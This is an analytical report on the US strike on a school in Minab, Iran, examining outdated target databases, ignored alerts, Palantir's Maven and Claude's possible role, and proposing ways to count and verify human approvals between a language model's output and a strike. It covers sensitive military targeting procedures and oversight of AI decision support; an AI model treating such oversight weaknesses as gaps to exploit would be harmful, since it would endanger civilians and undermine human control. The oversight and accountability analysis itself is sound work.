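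An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, explains that this tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

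Staff reviewed the building several times after the analyst's note, but nobody updated the entry. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". These reviews would count for little in the formula if each reviewer checked the building against the same outdated entry.

When the war began, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labeled the building as part of the base. Just Security adds that Central Command officers reportedly used this data to produce coordinates without checking it against current images or intelligence. That morning, after news that bombs were falling on Tehran, teachers were phoning parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Airwars (2026) assessed that at least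 two missiles hit the school and a pharmacy beside it. It identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, lower than the 175 in some early reports.

The weapons appear to have worked as intended. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian protection, called the strikes on the compound "perfectly precise" in comments carried by Polskie Radio, and thought misidentification was the most likely explanation. A program that compared the coordinates in the order with those of the validated target would have found no difference, because the validated target was the school.

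### What the approvers could have known

The evidence that the building was a school existed in several places, but the approvers may have had only the database entry.

| Evidence | Where it was | Whether it reached the target database |
|---|---|---|
| The fence, public entrances and sports field | Satellite images | No |
| The analyst's note from 2019 | A separate intelligence tool | No |
| The school's website and social media | The public internet | Apparently not |
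| Alerts that target intelligence was out of date | The Pentagon's target-development platform | The alerts were in the platform, but did not identify the building as a school |

The alerts mean the error was only partly hidden. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for reasons of "expediency". A later CNN report, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, attributes the decision to senior commanders rushing to provide targets at the start of the war.

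An approver who saw such an alert could not have told from it that the site was a school, but could have ordered a new check of the building. The decision to bypass the alerts therefore mattered at least as much as the missing note. However, an alert may not have stood out much. The Decoder reports that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. If much of the Iranian list was similarly old, an alert about old intelligence would have done little to distinguish the school from hundreds of real bases.

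Ordinary procedure included two other steps that could have exposed the error. One was vetting, an optional check with the intelligence agencies, which could have brought in someone who knew about the analyst's note. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting before the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before operations against Iran, but The Decoder found it unclear whether the review included vetting.

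Bryant told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence stopped the center from updating the list. No one has publicly confirmed whether the school was on it.

The timing of reviews may have added to the problem. A former senior defense official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said specialized analysts designate targets years in advance, with layers of oversight. A target may then go unreviewed until a commander considers striking it. The second review then comes when staff are busiest, with many other targets to check before the war begins.

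The Pentagon has not published how many people approved the target. Three is a typical number for a planned air strike. If three people approved the school from its database entry, all three relied on a label that had been wrong for about a decade.

### Maven's part in the strike

Early reports on the deadly school strike in Iran mostly blamed people. Officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike and that human error probably did, according to Gizmodo. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign.

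Software plays a larger part in accounts of the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Bloomberg reported in September that investigators had found a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also lists cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Its headline blames the AI system, but the article describes reliance on Palantir's system as one of several contributing factors.

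The March and September accounts may both be right. No vision or language model had to misidentify the building, because people had put it in the database years earlier, when it was part of the base. But software could have carried the old label from the database to the commander faster than anyone could check it, and a record shown beside live data in a modern system may look more current than it is. "Reliance" could mean either of these or something else, and the public accounts don't include what Maven showed the approvers.

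Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. This denial is narrow, because software can work as designed and still pass on a wrong record. The former defense official quoted by Reader Supported News said the agencies build their target databases on Maven. But if the ignored alerts were also in Maven, the software did flag the problem and people overrode it. CNN's sources did not name the platform.

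No public evidence establishes that a language model had any part in this strike. The reports that Claude helped suggest about 1,000 targets on the first day concern the whole campaign, and Polskie Radio noted that it was unclear whether Maven and Claude had been involved with this target. A count of the human decisions behind the Minab strike therefore has to start from the database entry rather than from a model's output. The case is still relevant to language models because a model summarizing the entry would have repeated the label, and every later approval would have had the same weakness.

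The usual question is whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) call this question narrow in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, and the evidence supports this view well. Even a firm "no" would not explain why several reviews and an unknown number of approvals missed a school that had its own website.

### What the Pentagon has not released

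According to CNN, military investigators finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment within a week, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. Analysts normally examine all the relevant intelligence in a third stage, but commanders had not ordered it by early July. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time.

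The independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. The same official said the delay since then was due to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Cohen's other sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews, so only a handful of officers could see material that might help commanders avoid similar mistakes. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

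Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the findings. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported one such demand on July 13 in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In a letter of July 24, Kaine asked how analysts can formally report doubts about a target, what review follows, and why the school stayed on the list for years. He wanted answers by August 14. O'Connor reported that the findings were still unpublished on November 26.

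Without the findings, nobody outside the government can count the human decisions that led to this strike. The missing facts include who approved the target, what each approver saw, whether the agencies vetted the target, who decided to bypass the alerts, and how Maven displayed the entry.

### AI checks before a strike

Central Command has since given AI a larger role in checking targets. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, summarizing a Bloomberg report from September, describes how the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command has also added more publicly available information and tightened the review of planned targets before anyone authorizes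 a strike.

A machine check is not an approval, even if the software can block the strike, so an investigator should list it separately from the count. An officer who has to clear a flagged target can add an approval to the count, unless the same officer has already approved that target.

The check may still stop more errors than another approver would. If it exposes half of the previously hidden errors, c falls from 40% to 20%. With three approvers who each catch half of the visible errors, the share of errors that passes then falls from 47.5% to 30%. That share stays at 47.5% if the approvers dismiss the flags without reading them.

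Software is well suited to comparing every target on a list with recent images, other databases and public maps, and to repeating the comparison on the morning of the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with a service such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Such a check might have found the school in Minab, which, according to Air Force Times, had its own website and was active on social media. But an enemy could list a depot online as a clinic, so a flag should lead to human review rather than automatically remove the target.

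The number of false alarms will largely determine whether people take the flags seriously. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten mistakes, and a software check flags eight of them along with 5% of the correct targets. Roughly one in seven of the 58 or so flags would be a real mistake. Spending half an hour on each flag would take officers 29 hours in total, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. But if the software flagged every target with an old image, and half the list had one, the reviews would take 250 hours. A commander in a hurry could easily decide to skip them all, much as CNN's sources described.

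The new checks also don't fix the source of the Minab error. Maven cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases by itself, according to The Yeshiva World. An analyst might correct a false label in Maven while the official entry stays wrong, and another headquarters could later choose a target from that entry. Some defense officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence will cause more deadly errors.

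A language model that checks another model's output may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A checker that uses different evidence, such as a new satellite image, is therefore likely to be more useful than a second model reading the same reports.

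### Whether AI reduces harm to civilians

Supporters of AI in targeting argue that it reduces civilian casualties by helping forces tell military targets from civilian ones, according to IBTimes Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. The failures at Minab give this argument some support, because people failed for seven years to copy an analyst's note from one system to another, and Maven is meant to connect such systems.

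People also make terrible mistakes without a language model. Crootof (2026) groups Minab with the 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 Kabul strike, which killed ten people, including seven children. A fair comparison would therefore set the software's errors against those of the people and procedures it would replace or assist. Speaking about Iran, former officials similarly told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

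Evidence from Maven's early use in Somalia does not support the claim that it protected civilians. US special forces began using Maven's computer vision there in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study that Airwars published with The Intercept in November, reports that civilian harm increased afterwards and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

The study cannot show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided is classified, so Shabibi could not compare strikes with and without them. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased civilian deaths without any new software. Maven also relied on computer vision at the time, not language models. The findings are a good reason to reject confident claims that the early system made strikes safer, but they can't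 be used to predict what the current one will do.

Shabibi also recounts a 2019 strike in Syria that shows how better detection can add to the danger. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is correct, the error was in treating the people inside as a threat, and the commander would not have made it if the software had missed the vehicle too.

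A force whose targeting becomes more accurate can still carry out more wrongful strikes if it attacks many more targets. Suppose a force without AI attacks 1,000 targets and 1% of them are mistakes. It carries out 10 wrongful strikes. If AI halves the error rate but lets the force attack 5,000 targets, it carries out 25. The extra strikes might shorten the war and save lives overall, as supporters could argue, but a lower error rate per strike would not be enough to prove that.

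## Checking a count and reporting it

Two investigators can follow the same counting rules and still get different figures if one has a unit's records and the other has only its press releases. The first can check every approval, handoff and delay, while the second has to infer most of them. Anyone publishing a count should therefore state how good the evidence is for each figure.

### Records that would verify a count

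An investigator inside a headquarters would want four kinds of record.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | The model's text, who opened it, what they decided and which program received it next | Spoken briefings and telephone calls |
| Permission settings | Whether the software lets one person send an order alone | What the orders allow, and who shares a log-in |
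| Written delegations of authority | Who may approve which strikes, and whether one officer holds several authorities | Spoken delegations, and officers who exceed their authority |
| Exercise records | How long each step takes, and which approvals people skip under pressure | The pace and strain of a real war |

The records are most useful together. Suppose the artillery unit's orders require both the targeting officer and the commander to approve each strike, and the software waits for a click from each account. If the logs show that the commander's click came within a second of the officer's on 40 strikes in one night, one person was probably using both accounts. That would mean only one person approved each of those strikes.

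An inspector can also test whether an approval is necessary. On a training copy of the software, the inspector disables the commander's account and tries to send a fire order. If the fire order goes out, the commander's written orders may require approval, but the software does not. If the fire order is held, the inspector waits a few minutes to see whether it goes out anyway. If it does, the commander's decision is a veto.

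A log entry that reads "approved, 16:05" shows that somebody made a decision, but not what that person saw. The log should also keep the model's text, the model's name and version, what was on the approver's screen, and any rejections. The US military admitted to Airwars that it can't tell whether specific airstrikes used AI, which suggests that it doesn't keep even the model's text, name and version in searchable form.

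An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, proposes a spoken record. In its example, a commander has 90 seconds to act on an ally's AI recommendation. The operator would read out the recommendation, the model's confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag about where the data came from. The commander would acknowledge each item by name before authorizing the strike, and a review afterwards would record most of the same details. This would cover conversations that a system log does not capture, but it would not show that the commander had checked anything, since acknowledging a confidence score of 0.94 takes only a moment.

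Inspectors can verify the usual path by sampling strikes, but sampling is a poor way to find a rare shortcut. If 5% of strikes bypass the commander, a random sample of 60 strikes has only about a 5% chance of missing the shortcut. If 1% bypass the commander, the same sample misses it more than half the time. Of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran, 1% would be 130 strikes. Inspectors therefore have to identify the shortest path from the orders and the permission settings.

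### Evidence available to outsiders

No government or armed force appears to publish a count of the approvals between a language model's output and a strike, so outsiders have to rely on doctrine, official statements, demonstrations and news reports. Doctrine shows who may approve a strike but not who approved a particular one. Officials promise a human decision but don't say how many people approve a strike or what those people see. A demonstration shows what the software can do with one user's permissions. News reports include details that officials won't disclose, but these often come from unnamed sources who don't separate the language model from the rest of Maven.

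CSIS based its account of Maven on demonstrations, company documents, interviews in Manson's book and news reports. It concluded that the system can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The evidence for speed is much better than the evidence for quality, because CSIS cites no measurement of how often approvers catch mistakes.

Four grades are enough to separate strong evidence from weak:

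- **A:** An independent checker has compared the figure with the unit's own records.
- **B:** An official document or a named person with direct knowledge describes it.
- **C:** It is an inference from doctrine or a demonstration, or it comes from unnamed sources or a company that sells the system.
- **D:** It is an assumption made for an example.

Each figure gets its own grade, because an investigator may know the number of approvers from written orders but not know the delay. Repetition doesn't raise a grade, so ten articles that repeat one anonymous official's estimate still support only a C.

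### The four uses on one scorecard

The figures in the scorecard come from the earlier depot and launcher examples. Courses of action take up four rows because campaign plans and strike options follow different paths. One column shows the grade for the evidence that US forces use a language model in this way, and the next shows the grade for the number of approvals. All the handoffs and delays are grade D.

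| Use and path | Approvals | Vetoes | Handoffs (automatic) | Delay | Grade of the use | Grade of the approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence summary, usual | 5 | Unknown | 7 (4) | 76 h | B | C |
| Intelligence summary, shortest | 1 | Unknown | 1 (1) | 7 min | B | D |
| Course of action (campaign plan), usual | 4 | Unknown | 7 (4) | 3 weeks | B | C |
| Course of action (campaign plan), shortest | 2 | Unknown | 5 (4) | 4 days | B | C |
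| Course of action (strike option), usual | 2 | Unknown | 2 (2) | 25 min | C | C |
| Course of action (strike option), shortest | 1 | Unknown | 2 (2) | 6 min | C | C |
| Target nomination, usual | 3 | Unknown | 1 (1) | 50 min | C | C |
| Target nomination, shortest | 1 | Unknown | 1 (1) | 7 min | C | C |
| Asset tasking, usual | 2 | 1 | 1 (1) | 9 min | Unknown | C |
| Asset tasking, shortest | 1 | 1 | 1 (1) | 4 min | Unknown | C |

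Summaries get a B because a Pentagon spokesperson said that Maven drafts them. Campaign plans also get a B because officials have described what Thunderforge is for. The evidence for nominations comes mainly from unnamed sources. For asset tasking, public accounts point to a separate ranking program, and nobody has confirmed that a language model writes the orders.

The nomination rows are for a target that the model proposes. If the model only ranks targets that people have nominated, the usual path has two approvals. The asset tasking rows assume that the guns fire when ready and that an observer can still call a halt, which counts as the veto. Where a standing authorization lets software send the order, the shortest path for asset tasking has no approvals. The same is true for nominations if the model can also add its own targets to the board. Both zero counts are grade D.

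No figure earns an A. A single headquarters could change that by letting an inspector compare its permission settings and orders with the table.

The risk of helping an enemy is a good reason for a force to keep its delays secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the number of approvals. A launcher crew that knows the delay is nine minutes can plan to leave after eight, but it would learn little about when to move from the number of approvals.

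### When to count again

A count describes one arrangement on one date, so it should carry the date, the software version, the model version and the orders in force. Four kinds of change can make it wrong:

- A software update joins two systems, which can remove an approval as well as a handoff.
- A commander delegates authority, which can raise or lower the number of approvals.
- A model gains permission to act, for instance by adding a target to the board or sending an order.
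- Another model replaces the first, so approvers face different mistakes even if their number stays the same.

Each of these should trigger a recount before the unit relies on the new arrangement for a strike, and so should a new data source or a new kind of target. A large rise in the number of targets per approver calls for measuring review time again, even though the count hasn't changed.

Small changes, such as an administrator editing one account, are easy to miss. A program could compare the permission settings every night with those recorded at the last count and alert an inspector to any difference. The inspector would need to redraw only the step that changed. Each count could also expire after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and the recount would catch changes that leave no trace in the settings.

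Model replacements are likely to become more frequent. According to CSIS, Michael said after the dispute with Anthropic that the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded with any one model". The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a May 2026 print, sets a goal of putting new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It also calls for a registry of each system's version history and performance, which an inspector could use to see when a recount was due.

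Proposals differ on what should follow such a change. The article in The Cove suggests that Australia require a new legal review whenever a developer updates, retrains or replaces the model in a decision-support system. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced on June 4, would require retesting after any significant software update, but only for weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. The House print calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding" systems after material changes to their software, models or data. Its summary also mentions revalidation, but the emphasis is on speed.

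### Who could do the checking

The military's testers and inspectors have the best access. The Pentagon's independent test office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, already examines weapons before they enter service. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee wants this office to ensure that autonomous and AI systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. After that cut, the office would struggle to test each new model, let alone recount the approvals at every headquarters.

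Checking a count also requires reading the unit's orders, which military inspectors could do. A tester can find that the program lets one officer send an order, but the unit's orders specify which officer may do so.

The office that runs Maven should not be the only one to check it. In March 2026, the deputy defense secretary ordered Maven's oversight moved to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. The House print would also require that office to put new models into service quickly, and an office that Congress judges on speed has little reason to look for delays.

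Congress can demand records and send auditors from the Government Accountability Office. In April 2025, those auditors examined the Pentagon's wider program to connect the forces' command systems. CSIS reports that the auditors found "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned", so there may be useful exercise records that nobody has brought together. But Congress depends on the Pentagon's cooperation, and in late November its members were still waiting for the findings on the Minab strike.

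Palantir, whose software connects the language model to the rest of Maven, can probably see where the model's text goes better than the model's developer can. But it would be checking a product it sells.

### What Anthropic could see and control

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how little a model's developer may know about a strike. CSIS traces the dispute to the renegotiation of a July 2025 contract. Anthropic's existing terms restricted using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to remove those restrictions and add a clause permitting "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which required military vendors to remove Claude from products they used for Pentagon work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months.

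The restriction on weapons would have ruled out very little of what the scorecard covers, even if the Pentagon had kept it. Suppose Claude proposes a target and one officer accepts it with a click. A human has selected the target, so the weapon is not fully autonomous in the usual sense. The restriction would apply mainly to paths with no approvals. Even on those paths, Anthropic could enforce it only if it knew what happened to Claude's text after Maven received it.

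The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. A developer that doesn't know whether its model was used in a strike cannot count the approvals between the model's output and the strike. Amodei's assurance therefore adds little to the similar promises from Admiral Cooper and Palantir.

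Each side has so far won in court. According to The Cove, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, and an appeals court refused Anthropic an emergency stay on April 8. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal court in California found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. It also reports that a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law in September. The vote was 2–1. Anthropic sought a rehearing on October 13, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

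These cases are about whether the government could lawfully apply the label, not how many people must approve a strike, but the appeals court's reasoning is relevant to checking a count. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This doesn't contradict Amodei's statement, because a developer can shape a model through training without seeing any of its use. But it makes the Pentagon less likely to let a developer monitor its model during operations, because monitoring would give the developer more influence.

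A developer could still help without seeing any targets. ARI wants companies to document a system's tests, training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses before the Pentagon awards a contract. That information would help approvers know what to look for. The logs could go to the Pentagon's test office, which would not need the power to change the model.

### What Congress has proposed

Lawmakers have proposed several rules on human judgment and record-keeping, most of them in or alongside the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The Senate committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9 in June, but an attempt to bring it to the Senate floor failed in July (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The full House had passed its own version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A newer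 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. The final law may keep, change or drop any of the committees' AI provisions.

| Proposal | Human decision | Records | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defense bill | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with a way to intervene | Target selection data and logic, failures and near misses | Incidents, but no required number of approvals |
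| House committee's print | Categories based partly on human involvement | Auditability and traceability | Nothing yet, as the Pentagon would write the details |
| Kelly's bill | Ability to supervise, intervene or stop, "when appropriate" | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions | Approvals in past strikes, from the records |
| Schiff's bill | An accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements | The same, including the commander's identity | One commander's review of any target not already authorized |
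| ARI's proposal, not a bill | At least five seconds for a decision | Documentation before a contract | Seconds |

The Senate committee's bill would bar the use of AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Pentagon already uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09, and it would be no easier to measure in a statute. The bill also directs the Pentagon to prepare for AI agents "at scale and speed", according to Breaking Defense (2026), so it could increase the number of decisions people have to review.

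The House committee's provision matters more for language models because it covers more than weapons. It would require the Pentagon to write rules within a year for AI used in operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendation. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". His reason was that a conventional planning staff has checks and balances because it includes many people with different expertise, while an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow. William Bender, a retired general, supported oversight in the same article but worried that officials would be slow to loosen the rules as the technology improved.

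Kelly's bill would produce the best records for counting human decisions. Its record-keeping rule covers any AI capability the Pentagon operates, not only autonomous weapons, and includes what the human operators did, but it applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". The Arms Control Association's account of the Senate committee's text mentions records of target selection data and logic, but not of operators' actions. If the final law omits operators' actions, an auditor may be able to find out why the software picked a building but not who approved the strike.

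The bill would also require reports of cases where AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no strike followed. These reports would help measure how well approvers catch errors. If approvers stopped 45 wrong targets and missed five, they caught 90% of the known errors, though this figure would exclude errors nobody discovered.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 8, comes closest to setting a minimum number of human decisions. It would require the systems it covers to get a designated commander's independent review before using force against previously unauthorized targets. This seems to set a minimum of one approval, though the commander could avoid the review by authorizing a set of targets in advance. The bill covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon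 systems, and Maven might fall outside it for the same reason it may fall outside Directive 3000.09.

None of these bills requires a set number of approvals for every strike, and there is a reasonable case against doing so. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, warns that talk of a human "in the loop" sets no threshold for the quality of that person's involvement and encourages policymakers to "slap a human in" the process. DiNapoli adds that whether a driver using adaptive cruise control is in or on the loop depends on how someone draws the loop. Fixing the start and end of the count solves that problem, but it still sets no threshold for the quality of each person's involvement. For example, three officers could meet a three-approval requirement by signing the same summary without reading it.

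It would be better for Congress to require the Pentagon to report its counts before deciding on a minimum. The House print already provides for reports twice a year through 2032, listing the systems and uses that the Pentagon has approved, restricted or suspended. Congress could ask that each entry also give the number of approvals on the shortest and usual paths, with the delays in a classified annex.
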